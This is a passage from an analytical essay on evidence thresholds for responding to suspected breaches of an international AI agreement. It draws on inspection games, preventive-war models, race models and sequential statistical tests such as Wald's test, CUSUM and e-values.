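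Some scholars of international law doubt that punishment matters much. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that most breaches result from ambiguous treaty language, limited capacity or slow social change, and that consultation resolves them better than penalties do. If they are right, punishing many real breaches has the same drawback as punishing after a false alarm, because a penalty cannot deter a breach that nobody chose. Downs, Rocke and Siverson, in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, list problems of control among the sources of uncertainty in arms races. Such a problem could arise under an AI agreement if a company exceeded the cap without its government's knowledge. But Downs and colleagues point out that ambiguity cannot explain why several countries built ships well over their announced size under the naval treaty that the great powers negotiated in Washington after the First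 World War.

### What a missed violation costs

The threat to suspend or end an agreement deters only a party that still needs the agreement after cheating. Suppose a secretly trained model would permanently shift 0.5 a month from the inspector to the violator, for example because the violator could demand better terms in every later dispute. At a discount factor of 0.99, that shift is worth 50. With the evidence from the example above, no cut-off deters a one-off gain of more than about 19, even if an alarm ends the agreement. The inspector therefore needs a response that stops the violation, and it loses 50 if it misses the violation.

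With these figures, the one-shot cost rule gives very different thresholds for different responses. An 18-month suspension costs the inspector 14 whether or not the other side cheated. If the suspension includes measures that reliably stop a violation, it is worthwhile once the probability of a violation reaches 28%. Ending the agreement permanently costs almost 50, so it would be worthwhile only if a violation were nearly certain.

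The cost rule weighs a response only against the violation it might stop now. It leaves out deterrence, which is the cartel's only reason for starting a price war, so the parties to an AI agreement would probably have to consider deterrence as well.

For nuclear weapons, political scientists have modelled a much more drastic response, a preventive attack. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro consider a state that can invest in arms that would later shift the balance of power. Its rival observes the investment imperfectly and can attack before the arms are ready. If the attack would do more harm than the shift in power, the rival does nothing and the state arms in peace. If the shift would do more harm and the rival can see the investment clearly, the state expects an attack and does not arm. War over the investment therefore requires both a large shift in power and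 poor information.

A small example shows how mistaken attacks happen. Suppose one state can run a weapons programme that costs it 5 and shifts 50 to it from a rival. The rival can attack, which costs the rival 20 and the target 30. The rival detects half of all programmes and never detects one that does not exist. In equilibrium, the first state runs a programme 57% of the time. When the rival detects nothing, there is still a 40% chance of a hidden programme. Its expected loss from not attacking is then 40% of 50, or 20, which equals the cost of an attack. The rival attacks in half of the cases where it detects nothing, and 60% of those attacks hit a state with no programme.

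This inspector never has a false alarm in the statistical sense. It attacks by mistake only because it misses programmes so often that finding nothing doesn't reassure it. If it could detect more than 56% of programmes, starting one would no longer be worthwhile and neither side would have a reason to fight. Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where American forces found no active nuclear weapons programme.

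In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model a state's nuclear weapons programme over time, with another state imperfectly observing its effort and progress. While success seems far off, an attack is not worthwhile, so the other state tolerates the programme. As the estimated date of success approaches, the threat of an attack becomes credible, and the two sides may then reach a deal or fight.

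With the costs above, and leaving aside deals and new evidence, postponing an attack by a month saves 1% of its cost, or 0.2, but risks losing 50 instead of 20. Waiting is therefore better if the chance that the programme succeeds within the month is below about 0.7%. The decision depends heavily on an intelligence estimate of progress, and an estimate that overstates progress can lead to an attack on a programme that was years from success.

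Changes in technology could move states from the peaceful case to the dangerous one. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a race between tools that help states hide a nuclear programme and tools that help others find it. They start with detection ahead, at 50 points to 20 on an abstract scale, then let AI improve concealment smoothly while detection improves in occasional jumps, usually after a crisis. They use the scale to structure the analysis, not as a forecast. They note that a sudden improvement in detection might make a state that is hiding a programme pause or give up, or instead rush to finish.

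### When it pays to wait for better evidence

A state that suspects a violation usually has a third option, to wait and learn more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed such choices in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of developing a natural area. A developer who builds now cannot restore the area if preservation later turns out to be worth more, but one who waits can still build. Even a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk should therefore weigh the lost chance to use later information against building now. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value".

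In arms control, waiting can be irreversible too. Suppose the probability of a violation is 60%, and evidence due in a month will settle the question. Missing a violation costs 50. An irreversible response costs 50 if the other side is innocent, and a suspension that the inspector can lift after a month costs 5. Either response stops a real violation at no further cost. The table gives the expected loss from each choice.

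| Chance that a violation becomes irreversible within the month | Wait for the evidence | Irreversible response now | Suspension now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 20 | 2 |
| 50% | 15 | 20 | 2 |
| 80% | 24 | 20 | 2 |

If the inspector's only alternative to waiting is the irreversible response, it should wait unless the violator has more than a 67% chance of finishing. If it can suspend the agreement instead, it should wait only when that chance is below about 7%. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger when the only other option is irreversible than when the inspector can respond temporarily.

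Waiting also has no option value if the new evidence couldn't change the decision. A government that has already decided to respond whatever next month's power readings are gains nothing by collecting them. As the violator gets closer to finishing, each month of waiting does more harm, so the threshold should change with time.

### Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening preventive sabotage of any such project. Sabotage might begin with covert interference in training runs and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

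Critics have questioned whether states could see enough to make this work. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that a state watching chips and data centres could miss an advance in algorithms, or mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance. In the preventive attack example, that would put the detection probability below the level that keeps the peace, so states would have reason to attack even when they had found nothing.

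In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis objects to the point at which sabotage would begin. The MAIM proposal gives much attention to AI systems that improve themselves with little human involvement, but Abecassis argues that this process could move too fast for a rival to recognise it and respond, so he wants an earlier threshold. An earlier threshold would give the inspector more time to respond, but more harmless projects would cross it, probably causing more false alarms.

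The mildest forms of sabotage, such as a cyberattack that delays a training run by two weeks, do limited harm to an innocent project, so by the cost rule a state could use them on fairly weak evidence. They may also achieve little against a guilty project. If the victim mistakes the sabotage for a technical fault, it doesn't learn that anyone has responded, which weakens deterrence.

More transparency would make AI projects easier to observe but could also make them easier to sabotage. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, points out that every additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. When the threatened response is sabotage, that includes where to strike. States with harmless projects would then have a good reason to hide them, so concealment would be weaker evidence of a violation.

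### When the response is to race

A government that suspects cheating might also respond by resuming its own AI development. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models the final stage of a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The leader pays a cost I to deploy its system. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader gains a prize V while the follower gets little or nothing. Otherwise there is a catastrophe and each side loses D.

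Suppose that I = 1, π = 80%, V = 2 and D = 10, and that the follower gets none of the prize. The leader's expected payoff is then −1.4 and the follower's is −2. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, which gives 0, but each would rather lead than follow. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same for both, so it does not affect the choice between leading and following. Raising D to 100 lowers both payoffs by 18 and leaves the incentive to go first unchanged. Tan concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe does not deter a race.

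This result assumes that the rival will deploy if you don't. Tan contrasts it with a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon (2025), in which the race has not yet started and mutual restraint can be stable if the risk outweighs the advantage of going first. A party to an AI agreement doesn't know which situation it is in, and evidence about the rival's compliance is its main way to find out.

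Although Tan's model has no inspector, its payoffs imply how probable cheating must be before racing is the better response. If the rival is cheating and about to deploy, racing ahead of it improves the outcome from −2 to −1.4, so a miss costs 0.6. If the rival is complying, racing lowers the outcome from 0 to −1.4, so a false alarm costs 1.4. The threshold is therefore a 70% probability of cheating. With D at 100, a miss still costs 0.6 but a false alarm costs 19.4, which raises the threshold to 97%. D affects only the cost of a false alarm because racing a compliant rival creates a risk of catastrophe that would not otherwise exist.

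By contrast, the threshold falls as D rises when the response stops the rival's project without starting another. Suppose that this response always works and costs 0.5 whether or not the rival cheated. If the rival cheated, it prevents an expected loss of 2 when D is 10 and 20 when D is 100, so the threshold falls from 25% to 2.5%. A government should therefore need less evidence to stop a rival's project when the technology is more dangerous, but more evidence to resume its own.

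The case against racing weakens if each side thinks its own system is safer. Suppose a government thinks its own project has an 80% chance of a safe outcome and the rival's has a 70% chance. With D at 100, the threshold for racing drops from 97% to 65%. Tan calls this extra incentive to lead the "saviour premium". Both governments may believe their own project is safer, but at least one must be wrong.

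In Tan's analysis, monitoring reduces the pressure to race when it shows that the rival is far from deployment. When it shows that the rival is close, the side that is behind may deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a promise to share the prize. In the example with V = 2 and equally safe projects, guaranteeing the follower 19% of the prize would reduce the cost of a miss to zero, so no evidence of cheating would justify a race. But the winner would have to keep that promise after gaining an overwhelming advantage over the other side.

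## Sequential tests without a deadline

The earlier example of waiting assumed that evidence due within a month would settle whether there was a violation. More often, a month of readings only shifts the odds, and the inspector must again choose whether to respond, drop the suspicion or keep watching. A sequential test is a rule for making that choice after every new observation. The classical theory assumes that the inspector can keep watching indefinitely.

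### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out the best-known rule, the sequential probability ratio test. It works as follows:

1. Start with a likelihood ratio of 1.
2. After each observation, multiply the ratio by the likelihood ratio of that observation.
3. If the result is at or above an upper boundary B, raise an alarm. If it is at or below a lower boundary A, accept that the party complied.
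4. Otherwise, take another observation.

The boundaries follow from the error probabilities. Any series of readings that ends in an alarm is at least B times as probable under a violation as under compliance. Together these series have a probability of 1 − β under a violation, so under compliance they have a probability of at most (1 − β)/B. Setting this equal to α gives the upper boundary, and the same argument gives the lower one:

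B = (1 − β)/α and A = β/(1 − α).

Suppose the inspector gets one reading a month from a suspected site. The reading is suspicious 75% of the time under a violation and 25% of the time under compliance, and is otherwise clean. A suspicious reading therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3, and a clean one divides it by 3. With α = 1% and β = 10%, the upper boundary is 90 and the lower one is about 0.10. Wald's approximate formulas then give an average of 7 months to a decision under a violation and 4 months under compliance.

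Those formulas treat the ratio as if it landed exactly on a boundary. Here it jumps from 81 to 243 and from 1/9 to 1/27, so an alarm requires five more suspicious months than clean ones, and acceptance requires three more clean months than suspicious ones. The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) give exact formulas for such signals, which put the averages at 9.4 and 5.9 months and the error probabilities at only 0.4% and 3.7%. If the inspector can tolerate errors of 1.1% and 11%, it can stop at 81 and 1/9, which takes 6.7 and 3.9 months on average.

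With other signals, the jump past the boundary can push one of the two errors over its limit, although their sum stays within α + β. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, note that boundaries of 1/α and β keep both errors within their limits but make the test slower than necessary. They recover part of the lost time by adjusting the ratio at each step.

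A test that always takes the same number of readings would need 13 months to meet the 1% and 10% limits, and 19 months to match the sequential test's actual error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test with error probabilities no larger than those of Wald's test needs at least as many observations on average, both under compliance and under a violation. The lecture notes call this result unexpectedly strong, since one might have thought that a test could reach one verdict faster by taking longer over the other.

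The proof requires independent readings that all come from the same distribution, and the inspector must know in advance what that distribution is under compliance and under a violation. If the violator hides its work well enough that only half of the readings are suspicious, the ratio drifts neither up nor down, the test takes 15 months on average, and it ends in an alarm only 37.5% of the time. The result also concerns only the average time to a decision, and even when the assumptions hold, about one violation in seven is still undecided after 13 months.

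### The cost of another month

Wald's test uses no prior, but an inspector still needs one to interpret the result. An alarm at a likelihood ratio of 243 raises a 1% prior probability of a violation to 71%, and a 10% prior to 96%. The Bayesian version starts from the prior and derives the test's boundaries from a loss function.

As before, let F be the cost of responding to a complier and M the cost of leaving a violation unanswered. Let *c* be the cost of one more month of monitoring. If the inspector currently puts the probability of a violation at *p*, its lowest achievable expected cost is

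V(p) = min{(1 − p)F, pM, c + E[V(p′)]},

where *p′* is the probability after the next reading. The three terms are the costs of responding now, dropping the matter and waiting. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem.

Suppose F = 1, M = 9 and the prior is 10%. An inspector that had to decide at once would be exactly at its threshold, with an expected loss of 0.9 whether or not it responded. If each month of monitoring adds 0.02 to the loss, the inspector should keep monitoring until the probability of a violation either reaches 96%, when it should respond, or falls to 0.4%, when it should drop the matter. Its expected loss, including the monitoring, is then 0.16. These boundaries correspond to likelihood ratios of 243 and 1/27, so this is the same test as in the last example. If each month adds 0.1, the inspector should respond at 50% and drop the matter at 1.2%, and its expected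 loss is 0.5.

An inspector whose view of the harms stays the same can therefore have a threshold of 10%, 50% or 96%, depending on how much the inspector loses by waiting. The 96% threshold applies only if a response works as well in the tenth month as in the first.

The boundaries stay constant over time. In *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a detailed version of Wald and Wolfowitz's proof, Skibinsky (1963) shows that the value of continuing depends on the current likelihood ratio, not on how many readings produced it. The inspector cannot recover what it has already spent on monitoring, and the supply of future readings is as large and as informative as ever. An inspector that reaches 90% in the third month is therefore in the same position as one that does so in the thirtieth. With a deadline, the second inspector would have fewer readings left,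 so the argument would fail.

An inspector can often also choose which evidence to collect next. Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, treat this as the same kind of stopping problem, in which the decision-maker needs to keep track of only the current probabilities. Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025), in *On Cost-Aware Designs for Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, add sources with different costs. When the permitted error is small, the best mix of sources has the highest ratio of expected information to expected cost, where information means the average change in the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. By that measure, a site visit that gives the right answer 99% of the time provides about as much information as eight of the monthly readings, so it is the better choice if it costs less than eight times as much as one reading.

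### When a complier starts cheating later

Wald's test assumes that the party has either been violating from the start or never will. A party that passes the test could start violating the next month. Letting the test run on is a poor solution, because evidence from the period of compliance offsets later evidence of a violation. Two years of compliance lower the likelihood ratio by a factor of about 530,000 in a typical case, and a violation that starts then takes another two years just to bring the ratio back to 1.

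Change detection deals with this problem. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace one of its main methods, the cumulative sum test, to E. S. Page's work on industrial quality control. The inspector adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios but resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log of the likelihood ratio of reading n).

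The test raises an alarm when W reaches a fixed threshold. With the monthly signals, W is a count that rises by one after a suspicious month and falls by one after a clean month, but never below zero.

The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the mean number of observations before an alarm if the party keeps complying. A single false alarm probability would depend on when the violation starts, and *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) points out that it is not well defined if nobody can assign probabilities to that date. The table shows the trade-off between average run length and detection delay for the monthly signals. The delay is the average for a violation that begins when the count is at zero, the worst case.

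| Count that triggers an alarm | Average run length under compliance | Average detection delay | Chance of a false alarm in ten years of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72 months | 5 months | 82% |
| 4 | 232 months | 7 months | 40% |
| 5 | 716 months | 9 months | 15% |

Each extra step roughly triples the average run length and adds only two months of delay. Halme and Koivunen report the general result that, for long run lengths, the shortest possible delay is about the logarithm of the run length, divided by the average information in one reading. Reducing false alarms therefore adds less delay when readings are more informative.

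In *Quickest Change Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, Yilmaz, Hou and colleagues applied the cumulative sum test to simulated quantities of low-enriched uranium, where a diversion was hard to see by eye. The test does not require the diversion's start time, unlike a conventional test that compares the data before and after the diversion.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no test with a given average run length has the shortest delay for every possible starting date. Lorden therefore judged tests by their longest possible delay over all starting dates and all earlier readings. The cumulative sum test is optimal by that standard. If the harm from delay compounds, for instance because a secret AI project speeds up its own research, the inspector should add a fixed amount to the test's running total each month so that it raises an alarm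 sooner.

Albert Shiryaev's rule is the Bayesian alternative, and it needs a prior for when the violation starts. Suppose a complier has a 1% chance of starting to cheat in any given month. The inspector raises its current probability of a violation to account for this chance, then updates on the new reading by Bayes' rule, and raises an alarm once the probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the alarm has at most a 10% chance of coming before any violation. The threshold is constant because the risk of a violation starting is the same every month.

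Under this rule, the inspector's estimated probability of a violation never falls below about 0.5%, however many clean readings it sees, and six suspicious months in a row are enough to raise that probability above 90%.

All these tests will eventually raise a false alarm against a complier. Five suspicious months in a row trigger even the strictest test in the table, whatever came before. A complier has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing them in any given five months, so over unlimited time a false alarm is certain. Raising the trigger only postpones it. The same is true of any test that limits the average delay in detecting a violation, whenever the violation starts. Some run of readings must set off such a test even after a spotless record, and a complier can produce that run by bad luck.

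A test with a long average run length can also have a high risk of an early false alarm. A rule that raises an alarm in the first month half the time, and otherwise in month 1,431, has an average run length of 716 months, the same as the last test in the table. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) therefore adds a second requirement. If the required average run length is γ, the chance of a false alarm in the first *n* periods must be at most n/γ, for every *n*. An AI agreement that specifies only an average run length would allow a rule like the one above.

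### Run lengths in an inspection game

The inspected party's incentives give another reason to use average run lengths. Avenhaus and Okada study an inspector that announces a sequential test and then applies it indefinitely. The later the inspector catches a violation, the more it loses and the less the violator loses. Both lose less from a false alarm if it comes later.

They show that the inspector then needs only two numbers to choose a test: the average run length under compliance and the average run length under a violation. For any given average run length under compliance, the inspector should pick the test that minimizes the average run length under a violation when the violator follows its best plan. As in the earlier leadership games, the inspected party's payoffs determine how long the average run under compliance should be, and the party complies. If neither side cares about timing,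 the overall α and β are enough to choose the test.

This gives a strategic justification for what quality controllers already did, but it depends on an approximation. Avenhaus and Okada approximate exponential discounting with a straight line, which works only if the run lengths are short compared with the time over which the players discount. At a discount rate of 1% a month, the linear approximation would make a false alarm after 716 months a gain for the complier. For run lengths this long, the inspector would need the whole distribution of alarm times.

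### Checking as often as one likes

An inspector that runs an ordinary 1% test on all its data every month will eventually raise a false alarm. Searching old records for the date when a violation might have begun also makes false alarms more likely. In Song's (2026) simulations in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, thresholds that gave false alarm rates of 4–6% for one date chosen in advance gave 30–51% when the search covered all candidate dates.

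Anytime-valid tests limit the probability of a false alarm to α, however often the inspector looks. They use e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as the winnings from betting against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. For example, an inspector might start with a stake of 1 and bet against compliance. A suspicious month triples the stake and a clean month cuts it to a third. If the party complies, each month multiplies the stake by an average of 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 1, so the inspector cannot expect to gain.

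More generally, an e-value is a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 under compliance, and an e-process is a version updated over time whose average stays at most 1 no matter when the inspector stops. If the party complies, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. For an α of 1%, the inspector raises an alarm when the stake reaches 100, and can check daily, stop early or extend the monitoring without pushing the chance of a false alarm above 1%. The power-use test of Kimpson and colleagues gives the same kind of protection.

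The stake in this example is the likelihood ratio, so the test is Wald's test without the lower boundary, as *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out. It takes 10 months on average to detect a violation that was there from the start, compared with 9.4 for the two-sided test. It eventually detects every such violation, but it never clears anyone.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) avoids this by running two e-processes at once. One collects evidence against the claim that an AI system has no failure modes, and the other against the auditor's claim that it will find one. The auditor can choose each test case based on earlier results. An AI inspectorate could use a similar design to clear sites as well as accuse them.

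Even unlimited time does not guarantee detection if compliance can take many forms. Ramdas works out when a test can keep α fixed forever and still be certain to catch every violation eventually, assuming independent readings from an unchanging source. Roughly, there must be a list of possible findings such that each kind of violation makes at least one of them more probable than any kind of compliance does. If a hidden data centre's readings exactly match those of some legitimate smelter, this condition fails and the inspector needs a different sensor.

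Late violations also remain a problem, because an e-process has almost no stake left after two years of compliance. The inspector can start a new bet at every possible starting date, as in the cumulative sum test, but Song notes that combining these bets without adjustment guarantees only an average run length of at least 1/α. To keep the lifetime guarantee, the inspector has to divide α among the bets.

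Suppose the inspector starts one new bet a year and gives the bet in year *k* a share of 1/(k(k + 1)) of a total α of 1%, so that the bets never use more than 1% in total. The first year's bet needs a likelihood ratio of 200 and takes about 10 months to catch a violation that starts when the bet does. The tenth year's bet needs a ratio of 11,000 and takes about 18 months. Both times are longer than the 6.61-month response window in Gan's example with a two-month response lag.

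## How the required evidence changes as a deadline approaches

The sequential tests described so far have constant thresholds because the inspector can always get another reading. With a response window, the inspector can get only a limited number of readings. The window closes at the last useful moment, the latest time at which a decision to respond would still take effect before the breakout. In Gan's scenario with a two-month response lag, the window closes 6.61 months after the breach.

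### Working backwards

Problems with a fixed end are usually solved by backward induction. The inspector works out what it would do at the last useful moment, uses that to decide what to do one period earlier, and so on back to the present. At each step it weighs stopping against waiting, as in the Bayesian test without a deadline, but with a deadline the value of waiting also depends on how many readings are left, as Yu (2026) explains in *CC-AOS*.

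This example again uses F = 1, M = 9 and the monthly reading that is suspicious 75% of the time under a violation and 25% of the time under compliance. Monitoring adds no loss, but a violator has a 10% chance each month of completing its breakout early. A response stops any violation still under way. A completed violation brings a loss of 9 whatever the inspector does.

At the last moment when action can still help, waiting for more evidence has no value, so the one-shot rule applies and the threshold is F/(F + M), or 10%.

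One month earlier, take an inspector that puts the probability of a violation at 15%. Responding at once costs 0.85 on average, because the other side is innocent 85% of the time. If it waits, it can lose in three ways:

- The violator completes its breakout during the month, at an expected loss of 0.15 × 0.1 × 9, or about 0.14.
- A complier produces a suspicious reading and the inspector responds to it, at an expected loss of 0.85 × 0.25, or about 0.21.
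- A violator that is still at work produces a clean reading and the inspector lets it go, at an expected loss of 0.15 × 0.9 × 0.25 × 9, or about 0.30.

These add up to 0.65, so the inspector should wait, although the same 15% probability would justify a response a month later. For a general probability *p*, the expected loss is 1 − p from responding and 0.25(1 − p) + 2.925p from waiting. The two are equal at p = 0.204, so the threshold one month before the last useful moment is about 20%.

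Repeating the calculation for earlier months gives the middle column below. The other columns use different monthly chances of early completion. Each threshold is the probability that there is a violation the inspector can still stop.

| Readings still to come | Threshold, no early completion | Threshold, 10% chance a month | Threshold, 30% chance a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 29% | 15% |
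| 4 | 90% | 29% | 15% |
| 3 | 75% | 27% | 15% |
| 2 | 50% | 27% | 15% |
| 1 | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With a 10% chance of early completion, the threshold for responding levels off at about 30% when the deadline is far away. Without the informant, the evidence about the suspicious industrial site gave a 24% probability of a violation. At that probability, an inspector using the middle column should wait if at least two readings remain and respond if one or none remains. With the informant counted as independent, the probability was 61%, which is enough to justify a response at any point in that column.

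### What another reading is worth

If an inspector puts the probability of a violation at 24% with several months left, the signs may still fade, and by waiting it will have avoided a false response. As the deadline approaches, fewer readings remain that could change its mind, and at the last moment when a response would still be useful, there are none. The threshold for acting falls because waiting loses its option value, while the harms from a false response and a missed violation stay the same.

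When waiting carries no risk, the inspector should respond early only if no later readings could change its decision. With five readings left, that requires odds of 27 to 1, because five clean readings would divide the odds by 243 and leave them at 1 to 9, the one-shot threshold. Even then, the inspector gains nothing by responding early, because a response at the end would be just as effective.

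If the chance of early completion is 30%, waiting is so dangerous that the inspector acts on thin evidence even months before the deadline, and the threshold for acting falls only from 15% to 10% as the deadline approaches. The threshold therefore falls steeply when the inspector knows the deadline and early completion is rare.

### What the theorems require

Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* (2007), studied a decision-maker who has to choose between two hypotheses before a random deadline. The decision-maker loses 1 for a wrong answer, *c* for each period of delay and *d* if the deadline arrives first. The best rule is to keep observing while the probability of one hypothesis lies between two thresholds. Frazier and Yu proved that the thresholds move towards each other or stay put over time, and that they meet if the deadline is certain to arrive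 eventually.

The proof compares the same belief at two dates. At the later date the deadline is closer, so continuing is worse than it was at the earlier date, while stopping is just as good, apart from the delay already incurred. Any belief that justifies stopping at the earlier date therefore also justifies stopping at the later one.

The theorem assumes that the readings are independent and come from an unchanging source. The deadline must be independent of the readings, and the decision-maker must know its distribution. As long as the deadline has not arrived, the chance that it arrives soon must not fall over time. The penalty for missing the deadline, *d*, must also be at least 0.5. Someone who guesses between two hypotheses never expects to lose more than 0.5, so if the penalty were smaller, letting the time run out might be better than guessing, and the thresholds could then move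 apart.

Frazier and Yu simulated weak signals, with probabilities of 55% and 45% under the two hypotheses, and a deadline that arrived after 40 periods on average. When the deadline was less predictable, the thresholds came together earlier, because time could run out sooner. Late decisions were also less accurate than early ones, so an inspector's late alarms are less reliable even under the best possible rule.

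In *The Wiener sequential testing problem with finite horizon* (2004), Gapeev and Peskir solved a version with continuous observation and a fixed deadline. The evidence is a randomly fluctuating signal whose average trend depends on which hypothesis is true. The two thresholds become curves that meet at the one-shot level when the deadline arrives.

### When only violators have a deadline

Frazier and Yu's theorem does not quite cover the inspector's problem, because it assumes that the deadline is independent of which hypothesis is true. The inspector's deadline is a breakout, which can happen only if there is a violation.

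*Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2026) studies deadlines that depend on the hidden truth. In one example, an employer interviews a candidate of unknown ability. Hiring a good candidate brings a gain and hiring a bad one brings a loss, and good candidates tend to take other jobs sooner. An inspector is in a similar position, because the chance to stop a real violation expires, while a false response does harm whenever it is made.

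They found that the threshold in such problems need not fall steadily. In three numerical examples where both kinds of candidate leave at constant rates, but good ones leave faster, the threshold rises for most of the period and drops steeply near the end. If the chance of keeping a good candidate falls suddenly at some date, the threshold jumps up at that date. In all their examples the threshold ends at the one-shot level, and they proved this result under additional conditions.

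The inspector's example has the same shape if the threshold refers to the probability of any violation, completed or not:

| Readings still to come | Threshold for a violation that can still be stopped | Threshold for any violation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 29% |
| 4 | 29% | 31% |
| 3 | 27% | 31% |
| 2 | 27% | 33% |
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 0 | 10% | 16% |

Both columns describe the same rule, so an inspector using either would respond to the same findings. By the last useful moment, 41% of violators have completed their breakout, so the one-shot rule gives a threshold of 16%, the same as for a response that works 59% of the time. An agreement that states its threshold as a probability should therefore specify which of the two probabilities it uses.

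### When any detection before the deadline counts equally

The falling threshold also depends on weighting the two errors by the harm they do. An inspector might instead cap the probability of a false alarm at α for the whole window and maximize the chance of detecting a violation by the deadline. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) shows that, if the readings follow a bell curve, the best test for this inspector is the ordinary fixed-sample test on the total of all the readings, which never raises an alarm before the deadline.

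Until the last reading arrives, it could still be low enough to cancel all the earlier ones. An early alarm would therefore include some cases that the last reading would have cleared, and those cases use up part of the α that the inspector could put to better use in the final verdict. This result comes from an objective that gives no credit for early detection.

*Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) shows that any test that stops early can be replaced by one that takes all the readings and then raises an alarm in exactly the cases where the first test would have. The two tests have the same false alarm and detection probabilities, so a preference for stopping early must come from the harm that delay causes.

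In the example with monthly readings, an inspector who insists on early alarms detects fewer violations by the deadline. Suppose that six readings fit into the window and that α may be at most 5%. A test that raises an alarm at the fourth suspicious reading has a false alarm probability of 3.8% and detects 83% of violations. Because each reading is either suspicious or clean, the verdict can be certain before the sixth reading, so this test sometimes stops early. The anytime-valid test raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio reaches 20, which here takes three more suspicious readings than clean ones. Within six months, it detects 66% of violations and has a false alarm probability of 2.4%. However, it detects 42% of violations by the third month, before the other test can raise an alarm.

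Clerico and colleagues also consider rewards that shrink the later a violation is detected. If the value of an alarm decays exponentially, the inspector should bet more aggressively against compliance, as if the violation left stronger traces than it does. This produces earlier alarms but can lower the chance of ever raising one. For the monthly signals, their approximately optimal rule would never detect some violations if the value of detection fell by 63% in less than about 1.8 months.

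### When the reward is time saved

Now suppose that the inspector's gain from raising an alarm is proportional to the time left before the deadline. Dubey and Huo prove that, for a single stream of evidence, the best rule has a threshold that changes over time and never raises an alarm at the deadline. An alarm at that point would gain the inspector nothing, but a false one would do as much harm as it would have earlier.

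With the monthly signals, the threshold rises as the deadline approaches. If the inspector would give up 20 months of saved time under a violation to avoid one certain false alarm under compliance, it should require a likelihood ratio of 10 with three months left, 12 with two and 20 with one, and it should raise no alarm at the end.

Whether the evidence threshold in an AI agreement should rise or fall as the deadline approaches depends on how a violation causes harm. If a hidden data centre did damage every month it ran, for example by steadily improving a model already in use, stopping it late would prevent little of the harm, and a rising threshold would make sense. A training run that brings a gain only once the model is finished is closer to the first example, where stopping it on the last useful day is worth as much as stopping it on the first day.

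### After the last useful moment

Immediately after the last useful moment, the probability *r* that the response works is zero, so the evidence threshold for responding rises from its lowest value to a level that no evidence can reach.

In Gan's scenario with the two-month lag, this happens two months before the breakout. After that, the inspector may still obtain conclusive proof of the ongoing violation, but the response will come too late. An inspector that treated the breakout itself as its deadline would keep its threshold too high while a response could still work, and lower it when a response had become useless.

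In practice, governments will rarely know the last useful moment precisely, because they do not know exactly how long a response will take. Ludkovski and Sezer (2011) point out in *Finite Horizon Decision Timing with Partially Observable Poisson Processes* that a model can account for an independent delay between decision and effect by replacing the payoff with its expected value. The inspector's M then becomes rM, as it does for any response that may fail.

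Suppose the lag is equally likely to be one, two, three or four months and the breakout comes at a known date, with no chance of early completion. The other figures are unchanged, and a reading arrives every month. Backward induction then gives these thresholds:

| Months until the breakout | Chance that a response works | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 64% |
| 5 | 100% | 37% |
| 4 | 100% | 16% |
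| 3 | 75% | 18% |
| 2 | 50% | 21% |
| 1 | 25% | 31% |
| 0 | 0% | no response |

The probability of a violation needed to justify a response falls until delay starts to reduce the response's chance of success, and then rises again. It is lowest four months before the breakout, the last point at which even a slow response would be in time. Evidence that puts the probability at 20% justifies a response three or four months before the breakout, but not two.

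When a response's last useful moment passes, the case for acting disappears only for that response. A faster measure stays useful for longer, though it may also be harsher. If it did three times as much harm to a complier, its one-shot threshold would be 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. A government may also want to punish a completed violation to deter others, or to prepare its defences against the finished model. These responses have different benefits, so each needs its own threshold.

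### When nobody knows the breakout time

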